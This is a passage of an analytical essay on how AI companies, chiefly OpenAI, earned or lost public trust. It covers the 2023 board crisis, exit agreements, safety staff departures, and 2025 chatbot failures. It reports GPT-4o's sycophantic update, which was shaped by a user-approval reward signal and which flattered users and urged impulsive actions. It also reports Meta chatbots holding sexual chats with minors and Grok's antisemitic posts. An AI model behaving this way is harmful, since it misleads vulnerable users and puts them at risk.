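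| After Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic on safety, he lied to other directors to get her off the board. | Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' account as a whole and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". |

The story that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter is among the weaker examples, though it got the headlines. OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT, so whether the omission was serious depends on what management normally reported to the board. The OpenAI Startup Fund matters more, because OpenAI's structure limited how many directors could have a financial interest in the company, and Altman was a director. Even if he had no such interest, as OpenAI says, he owed the board an explanation of why the fund was in his name.

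The allegation about safety processes is the most important one for anyone deciding whether to believe OpenAI's safety claims, and Taylor's reply does not answer it. Even if the directors had no particular worry about any product, they may have been unable to find out how well the company checked its products. Toner said the inaccurate information made it "basically impossible" for them to know this. Her account is compatible with WilmerHale's finding and with Axios's November reporting.

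The statement that Altman had been forthcoming with Taylor and Summers is also limited evidence. The previous board had fired him for lack of candour, so he would have had a strong reason to be candid with the new one.

Toner conceded that Altman could offer an innocent explanation for any single case, but said that after years of such cases "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". One example published alone might have looked trivial, which may help explain the board's silence in 2023, but publishing none turned out to be worse.

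### Sutskever's memo

The most detailed evidence came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and his lawyers had an incentive to select the evidence that made Altman look worst. But the suit forced people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, including questions from OpenAI's lawyers.

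The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records sworn testimony from October 1, 2025, shows that Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In 2023 the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. At the start of the memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions of his removal, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

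The board had evidence in November 2023, but Sutskever acknowledged serious gaps in it when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo also repeated her account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Murati had got that account from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever had not checked it with him. Sutskever also had not spoken to several other people named in the memo. When asked why, he said it "didn't occur" to him.

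One section bears directly on safety. It accused Altman of lying to Murati, in a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, about what company lawyer Jason Kwon thought about OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. Sutskever had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to, and he said he had mistaken second-hand knowledge for knowledge. He had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he had not changed his view of Altman.

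He also called the removal process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience, which fits WilmerHale's finding that there was no full inquiry. He had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish her paper while she was a director, and at one point he had supported asking her to leave. This complicates Toner's account because Altman was not the only person who wanted her out, but it does not show that Altman told other directors the truth.

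### The trial and its outcome

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. In video testimony, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported Murati's testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Sutskever had relied on Murati for his memo, so hearing from her directly partly addressed the memo's main weakness.

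Sutskever repeated his accusation in court. By then, his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so although he had founded a competing company, he stood to lose a great deal if his testimony harmed OpenAI. He said he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, which means at least one of the 747 people who signed it thought Altman was a liar.

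Altman rejected the testimony depicting him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Musk's lawyers also questioned him about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had invested, including the payments firm Stripe and the fusion company Helion (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI described the suit as an attempt to damage a competitor.

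On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The Decoder (2026) pointed out that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not rule on the allegations. The verdict therefore did not settle who was telling the truth. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The dismissal appears to stand as of December 2026.

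### Did the later evidence vindicate the board?

In November 2023, the directors looked as if they might have had no evidence for removing Altman. It is now clear that they had a long memo, and that three of the people who worked most closely with him distrusted him for similar reasons. Two of them, Toner and Sutskever, had voted to remove him. The third, Murati, had tried to bring him back, so her testimony is harder to dismiss as self-justification.

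The three accounts are less independent than they look, because much of what Sutskever told the other directors came from Murati. His memo and her testimony should therefore not count as two separate confirmations of the same events. Toner's examples are more independent, since she was on the board at the time and they concern what Altman told the board or left out. An outsider should now take the accusation of poor candour seriously, but be more confident in the general pattern than in most of the individual incidents.

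The criticism of how the board removed Altman has also held up, even if the board was largely right about him. WilmerHale and Sutskever both described a hurried decision, and nobody has produced evidence that the directors checked the memo's claims with the people named in it.

No court or published investigation has ruled on whether Altman lied, and he has denied it. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a person accused of dishonesty did better by denying it than by apologising when the accusation was unresolved. The later disclosures did not restore the directors' power. Toner had been off the board for six months when she gave her examples. By the time a jury heard Murati's testimony, Altman had run OpenAI for another two and a half years, and investors valued the company at $852 billion.

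## 2024: exit agreements and the departure of safety staff

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many without knowing what the company demanded of departing staff. The terms became public in May 2024, within days of the resignations of OpenAI's two most senior safety researchers and a dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson over a synthetic voice. Anthropic's exit agreements became public that summer.

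### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity that vested over time. Employees tended to assume they would keep vested units, like salary already paid. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), a report for the news site Vox, showed that under the company's documents, employees could lose vested units. Piper's second report for Vox reproduced many of the documents, which set out the following procedure.

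1. A departing employee received a letter saying that anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". A release of claims gives up the right to sue.
2. The release contained a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade the employee to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life.
3. The employee could not tell anyone that the agreement existed.
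4. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

Companies often pay departing staff extra for a promise of silence, but OpenAI offered only the vested equity its employees had already earned. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

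OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee found a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his units and told him that it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional chances for holders of a private company's equity to sell it for cash. That would have left him with units he had no obvious way to sell.

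The company drew this authority from the incorporation papers of the holding company that manages its equity. The papers allowed the company to cancel the vested units of anyone who did not sign within 60 days, reduce a dismissed employee's holdings to zero, and decide who took part in tender offers. CNBC, quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, found that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

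### How the terms became public

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. That left him free to disclose his decision, which he did on an internet forum. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

Piper's first report appeared on Friday, May 17. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

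On Saturday Altman wrote on X that the clause should never have been in any OpenAI document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He had both apologised for the clause and denied knowing about it, the two responses that the experiments on apology had compared. In a leaked message to staff, Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, said that the clause dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

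The second report, on May 22, showed which executives had signed the documents. Kwon and the head of personnel, Diane Yoon, had signed a letter containing the 60-day threat. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation papers on April 10, 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his.

OpenAI then went further than Altman had on Saturday, saying it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. It said it was "incredibly sorry" that it was only now changing the language.

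Some former employees could not tell how freely they could speak. One email said that OpenAI "is releasing" the recipient, while others said only that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, hesitated to announce his release because he was still bound not to reveal that the agreement had existed. He asked for permission and got it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that estimated that hundreds of former employees had been silenced, noted that few had publicly confirmed their release. Piper later said she was confident that OpenAI had widely retracted the agreement. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to earlier all told her they had been released. The exceptions she knew of were people with mutual agreements, including Ilya Sutskever.

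### What the documents prove

The documents prove that OpenAI gave itself the power to cancel vested equity and that senior executives signed the relevant papers, and the emails prove that its representatives used that power as a threat. They do not prove that Altman read the clauses he signed, so Gizmodo went a little too far in reporting that the documents suggested he knew about them. Chief executives sign long legal papers drafted by their lawyers, and some surely don't read every page.

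Even if Altman was telling the truth, he led a company that asked for the public's trust and had signed documents giving it powers over employees' savings without knowing what those powers were. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in an April 2025 court declaration and said he had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic and was supporting Musk's side of the lawsuit, so his declaration is an insider's accusation rather than new proof.

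Nobody has produced a case that contradicts OpenAI's statement that it never took back vested equity. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented Kokotajlo without charge, wrote that Kokotajlo got his equity back. But the threat could still lead employees who believed it to sign and keep quiet. OpenAI's statement also did not cover the later threat to block equity sales. When Vox asked about that, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been eligible to sell and "we don’t expect that to change", which did not guarantee that they would remain eligible.

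For outsiders, the main consequence was that the silence of former staff had meant less than it seemed to. Suppose a company has a serious safety problem and ten people who know about it leave. If each has a 30% chance of speaking out, the chance that all ten stay silent is under 3%, so their silence is good evidence that there is no such problem. If a contract cuts each person's chance to 3%, all ten will stay silent about 74% of the time, and their silence tells outsiders very little. (The numbers are invented, and the sum assumes that the ten decide independently.)

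The agreements may not have been the main reason people kept quiet. Beth Barnes signed one when she left OpenAI, and she went on to lead METR, an outside evaluator that tests developers' models. She said that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions and she had sold her equity to avoid a conflict of interest. In her experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to prevent criticism, as did the companies' informal power to stop cooperating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends. If she is right, releasing former staff from OpenAI's agreements removed only a small part of the pressure to stay quiet. Even so, the head of an organisation that examines AI companies had secretly promised one of them not to criticise it.

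The news shocked many people inside OpenAI. CNBC saw a message that a departing employee had posted on the company's internal chat system in June. After hearing the leaders' explanations, the employee wrote, "my trust in them has been completely broken". One would expect such a message if employees lose the most trust when they learn of something the company had also kept from them, but it came from one person, and nobody published a survey of the staff.

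### The Superalignment team and its 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI's usual training methods relied on people rating a model's answers, which stops working once the answers are too difficult for people to judge. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". AI researchers need compute, or computing power, to run experiments. Because the promise included a specific figure, it was easier to check than most.

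*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, who all said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share through the quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. It published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that a lack of compute had held up its more ambitious ideas.

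One of Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a little for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The team lasted about ten months. At 5% a year, it would have been due about 4% of the July 2023 total by then, and Kahn's sources did not say whether it had received that much. Their account shows that OpenAI broke the promise if it meant 20% in each year, but does not establish that it did so under the other readings.

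The promise's vagueness does little to excuse OpenAI, which wrote the promise and used it to recruit researchers. In May 2024 OpenAI closed the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, so the team could no longer receive the rest of the promised compute. When senators asked that summer about OpenAI's "fidelity to its public promises", the company answered that the 20% had always been for safety work across the whole company and that it was keeping the commitment. Most readers had thought the compute was for the team, because the 2023 announcement introduced the team and the compute for "this effort" together. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check whether it kept the commitment under either reading.

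The reorganisation itself is easier to defend. OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its wider research division instead of keeping them separate. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the argument seriously while granting that critics had good reason for doubt. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model may influence it sooner, but they may also come under the same product deadlines.

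### Why Leike and Kokotajlo resigned

Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever and explained why on May 17. In posts that OODA Loop quoted, he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, until "we finally reached a breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes short of compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not say that any particular model was dangerous. Goldman (2024) reported that he closed by urging those who stayed to change the culture from inside.

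Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account of the shortage. They said it got worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped coming to work and the team lost its most influential advocate. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The first account suggests that the safety team suffered because of Sutskever's vote against Altman, and the second that OpenAI had never given the team the priority it had announced.

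Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as its models became more consequential. They put more weight on testing the models then in development than on theories about future ones. The dispute was partly about which research is useful, and Leike could have been wrong about that even if he was right about the broken promise. He joined Anthropic later that month, although a researcher with his reputation would have had offers whatever he said about his old employer.

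Kokotajlo's reasons were more directly about trust. He had joined in 2022 hoping that OpenAI would invest much more in safety as its models improved. He told The New York Times that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman appeared to agree but little changed. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in OpenAI's leaders and no longer believed they could handle AGI responsibly. Kokotajlo is a stronger witness than most people who resign in protest, because he believed he was giving up a fortune to be able to talk. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he had judged the company correctly.

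A third departure is harder to assess. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, said in a podcast interview that OpenAI had dismissed him after he sent the board a memo about weak security. The company's stated reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. He said the document contained nothing confidential, and that someone told him that without the memo he would have received only a warning. OpenAI later denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. He also said he had felt pressure to sign the staff letter of November 2023 and had refused, which is one more reason to doubt that all 747 signatories signed freely.

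Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers and other staff who had left OpenAI by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Rosie Campbell, whose AGI readiness team was also disbanded that year, testified at Musk's trial in May 2026 that OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization". According to NeuronFeed, she also said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's deployment safety board had evaluated it. Her example is more useful than most general complaints about culture because it concerns a specific check that came too late.

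### Anthropic's own agreements

Anthropic's founders had mostly come from OpenAI, and the company presented itself as the more careful of the two. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they were not allowed to mention. He said the company had offered them significant money to sign, but he did not know of any threat to their vested equity.

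Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had been removing the terms since June 1 because they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement could now say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

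McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden it. Anthropic then said it did not deny using confidential non-disparagement agreements and released that employee from his entirely.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What people stood to lose by not signing | Equity they had already earned | Severance pay they had not yet earned |
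| Who received the terms | Departing employees generally | People offered severance, and some staff outside the US |
| Could they mention the agreement? | No | No, in at least some cases |
| How outsiders learned of it | A former employee's posts, then leaked documents | A forum post based on private information |
| Response | Denial of knowledge, apology, then release unless the promise was mutual | Admission, an exception for safety concerns, permission to disclose |

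The difference in the first row is large. Someone who turned down Anthropic's terms gave up a bonus, and both clauses are common in American severance contracts. But a secret agreement affects outsiders in the same way whatever the employee received for signing it, because outsiders who don't know about it can't take it into account when a former employee says nothing critical. Anthropic began changing its contracts two weeks after the first Vox report but said nothing publicly until Habryka wrote about them. It might have earned credit for candour by disclosing its own agreements in May, when OpenAI's were being widely discussed.

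Piper thought Anthropic's leaders were probably bound by mutual agreements with OpenAI. If so, some of the people best placed to judge OpenAI's safety claims had promised not to criticise the company, and its offer to release people from such promises did not cover them.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The letter argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their technology than they have to disclose, and that employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not illegal.

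The letter asked companies to accept four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, signatory William Saunders explained what sort of information each one covers.

| Principle | What an employee could share about a risk | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agreements against criticism, and no retaliation through vested equity | Opinions and public information | Anyone |
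| 2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns | Confidential information | The board, regulators and an independent expert body |
| 3. A culture of open criticism | Confidential information, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The public as well |
| 4. No retaliation against people who go public after other processes have failed | Any confidential information, but no more than necessary | The public |

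Most of the argument was about the letter's fourth principle. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that whistleblowers need protection but said the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. Some of an AI company's secrets could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He also feared the letter would undermine an informal bargain in which companies let staff voice fears of catastrophe publicly as long as they kept company secrets. He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if anyone in the room might later go to the press.

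Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with that last point, based on her own experience. Her colleagues included her in launch discussions even though they knew she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This only partly answers Achiam, because objecting in a meeting is very different from publishing what was said there.

The letter's fourth principle was narrower than "carte blanche." It covered only information about risks, and once a company had a proper anonymous process, employees would have to try that first. Until then, the letter said, they should remain free to go to the public. Few companies had such a process, so most signatories would have had that freedom immediately. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, defended this as an incentive for companies to build a channel that worked, which would remove the need to go public first. Mowshowitz, who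 is usually a harsh critic of OpenAI, supported the first three principles but thought the fourth would do more harm than good.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, illustrated why the signatories wanted more than the first principle. He wrote that OpenAI's safety framework was thorough on paper, but that the team applying it might have too little time to finish its tests before a launch. An employee who saw this happen could complain only to the company. Removing non-disparagement agreements would not help, because information about the unfinished tests would still be confidential. Barnes's experience also suggests that removing these agreements would not be enough.

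Other critics wanted the letter to describe the dangers. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, from a centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for dwelling on contracts instead of warning people about bias, misinformation or loss of control. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also asked for the information the letter left out. The complaint is a little unfair to people who were still bound by confidentiality, but the letter disclosed no incident, which limits its value as evidence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer, and had signed because he believed every company should offer the protections the letter sought. A reader could support all four principles without thinking any worse of a particular developer's safety work.

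### The "Sky" voice

On May 13, at the start of the week of the resignations, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, using a voice called Sky. Altman posted the word "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man's romance with an AI assistant voiced by Scarlett Johansson. A week later Johansson said that Altman had asked in September 2023 to use her voice, that she had refused, and that he had asked again shortly before the demonstration. OpenAI suspended Sky. It said that the voice was that of another actress, whom it could not name, that it had cast her before approaching Johansson, and that it had not meant the two to sound alike.

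People seem to have objected mainly to how OpenAI got the voice. Sky had been available in ChatGPT since September 2023 without much complaint. Piper noticed the resemblance on May 17, before Johansson spoke, and joked about it in an article on another subject. By May 21, Kahn was describing a backlash and doubts about whether OpenAI was telling the truth. The voice was the same on both dates, but in between Johansson had described OpenAI's two requests to her. If she had said yes, OpenAI would presumably have advertised the likeness.

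This evidence has gaps. Many more people heard Sky after the demonstration than before it, and GPT-4o made it more expressive. Some listeners disliked its manner, which Piper called "slightly ingratiating". Others would think it wrong to imitate a performer's voice even if nobody had asked her permission. No poll from those weeks separated these objections. The voice worked as OpenAI had designed it to, so the dispute is a poor example of a product failure and cannot show whether such a failure would have damaged trust in the company less than the exit papers did.

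The dispute over Johansson's voice and the news about the exit agreements probably made each other worse for OpenAI. The company would not name the actress it said it had used, so outsiders could not easily check its denial that the voice was Johansson's, and they judged it by what they knew of the company's honesty. That week they also read Altman's claim that he had not known about the exit terms, and then saw his signature on the papers. Some people speculated online that OpenAI had cloned Johansson's voice or blended it with another. It was reasonable to trust the denial less after the exit papers came out, but nobody has shown that it was false.

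## 2025: chatbot failures and the decisions behind them

ChatGPT was working normally when OpenAI's exit paperwork and the closure of its Superalignment team became news. In 2025, chatbots from three developers plainly misbehaved, and in each case outsiders also learned something about how the company had built or approved the chatbot. Google's new model, by contrast, impressed even its critics, and the complaint was about a report the company had promised. OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit groups that year did not involve a product.

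### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they seemed to want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which the company acknowledged could be a risk to mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

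The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal partly rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

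That is an ordinary product failure. The revelation about OpenAI's conduct was how the update had passed review. Automated tests had looked good, and so had an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release had said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could show whether they were right. It chose to launch because the trial users liked the model, and on May 2 it wrote that this had been "the wrong call".

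Users could see the flattery for themselves, but they learned about the testers from OpenAI, not from a leak. This candour gave critics something new to complain about, and they used it immediately. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote on his blog that the company's biggest miss was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. ISPR's *Perils of presence*, a reposted article by a daily ChatGPT user, called the same passage the "most striking admission" in OpenAI's post.

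The criticism is a little too harsh. The testers had mostly worried about tone and style, and none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, pointed out that models often seem odd during development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. OpenAI weighed the testers' vague unease against what the newsletter estimated were hundreds of favourable signals. It judged the evidence badly, but nothing in its account suggests that it knew of the danger and hid it. In the 1995 trust model, this looks more like a failure of ability than of integrity.

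OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers look good. It also promised to announce small updates, which it had not done this time. Outsiders can check whether it announces updates, but they can't know how often a tester's doubts now stop a launch.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The fault in Meta's chatbots became public before the decisions behind it. The Wall Street Journal had found the chatbots holding sexually explicit conversations with users who identified themselves as minors, according to a Reuters (2025) commentary. Readers could have blamed weak filters.

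On August 14, 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) described an internal document of more than 200 pages, obtained by reporter Jeff Horwitz. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", told staff what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say. It allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child, give false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. One example of an acceptable remark to an eight-year-old was "every inch of you is a masterpiece". Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved the rules, according to Salon (2025).

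Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, according to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*. A spokesperson said such conversations should never have been allowed and called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies".

The passage permitting romantic talk seems to have been deliberate. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes the sentence that followed it, which forbade describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. Somebody had considered where to set the limit and had decided to allow romance. But the same sentence means that the explicit conversations the Journal found broke Meta's own rules. The document explains some of what the chatbots did, while the rest still looks like poor enforcement.

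Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform letting a user post troubling material is different from a company's own system producing it. Meta had spent years answering complaints about what other people posted, but it had written down in advance what its chatbots could say to a child.

The political reaction focused on conduct. Senator Edward Markey's office complained in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta had not revised the rules until the Reuters report exposed them, and concluded that Meta "fundamentally has no regard for child safety". This accusation concerns Meta's benevolence, so a better filter would not address it. However, Markey had already written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, so he was already wary of the company before the document became public. Official inquiries followed, and Meta and OpenAI added new rules for teenagers' chatbot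 use.

Even here, the effect of the chatbot's fault is hard to separate from the effect of the document. *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) described a second Horwitz article from the same day, about Thongbue Wongbandue, a man with a cognitive impairment who was fatally injured on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. He believed the chatbot was a real woman, and it had given him an address. Readers who were angry with Meta may have been reacting to the document, the death, or both. Publicity was also unusually heavy, and the wider reporting on Meta won a prize (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*).

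### Grok's posts and xAI's explanation

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on his social network, X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Three days later xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update that had introduced "deprecated code", meaning old code that should no longer have been in use. xAI said this code made Grok likely to echo posts on X, including extremist ones. The company said the code had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying language model.

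Outsiders could partly check this because xAI publishes Grok's standing instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the July 4 weekend xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The offensive posts came a few days later. In its apology, xAI mentioned a similar instruction not to be afraid to offend people, but said that Grok had received it through an unintended action.

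If old code caused the posts, xAI was careless with its software, whereas if the published instruction helped to cause them, xAI had deliberately loosened the chatbot's limits and the effects went further than it intended. Musk offered another explanation, that Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. All three causes could have contributed, and nobody outside xAI could test how much each mattered by rerunning the system without the old code.

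xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in the same month. On August 29 TIME reported that the company had still not published any safety report for it. The omission made xAI's account of the July posts harder to assess, since outsiders had no description of its usual testing to compare it with. A report on Grok 4 might not have predicted the posts, though. If xAI was right that the fault lay outside the language model, tests of the model alone would probably have missed it.

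The episode shows how a chatbot's conspicuous failure can draw attention away from its developer's conduct. The posts were offensive, easy to quote and visible to anyone on X. The missing report mainly concerned people who read safety reports, and TIME mentioned it in a single sentence of an article about Google.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro without its system card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, called it arguably the most capable model any company had released. But Google did not publish a system card with the model.

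Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed three promises that seemed to require such a report. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major releases more powerful than existing models, including the safety tests it had run. That October, it accepted a G7 code of conduct that committed it to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and any role that governments and other outsiders played in them.

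Google's explanation changed several times.

| Date in 2025 | What Google said or published |
|---|---|
| April 2 | A spokesperson said that tests had preceded the release and that a report was "forthcoming". |
| April 3 | The head of product for Gemini said there was no report because the release was "experimental". |
| April 16 | Google published a short model card, 22 days after the release. |
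| April 17 | Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". |
| April 28 | It added a 17-page document with the results of specific safety tests. |
| August 29 | It said that it was fulfilling its public commitments. |

Calling the model "experimental" was a weak defence, because Google had by then offered it to all its free users and had written on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, called the April 16 card "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He thought Google either had not finished its tests or had begun holding back results until a model reached all its users. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that without a card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested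 the model at all.

A report that comes a month late cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model during that month. The document of April 28 recorded a "significant" improvement in skills that included hacking, though Google judged it not yet dangerous. Google does have a partial defense, because the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from the commitments set no deadline. Google also promised, in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), to publish a fuller technical report once the model series was generally available, and a longer report appeared in June. One can also argue that the release date is the wrong thing to watch, since a dangerous model could do harm inside a company before the public sees it.

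The most damaging detail emerged in August, when Google confirmed to TIME that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had received Gemini 2.5 only after March 25. Google had told reporters that its models undergo rigorous checks by outside testers, including the institute, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception", which most readers would take to mean checks before release. The statement may have been literally true, but it gave outsiders a reason to read Google's later safety statements word by word.

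On August 29, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI. It called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name the outside testers. Neither the complaint nor the requests depended on any fault in Gemini, so the letter is the best evidence among these cases that a broken promise alone can provoke politicians, though it took five months and an organised campaign to produce.

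### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

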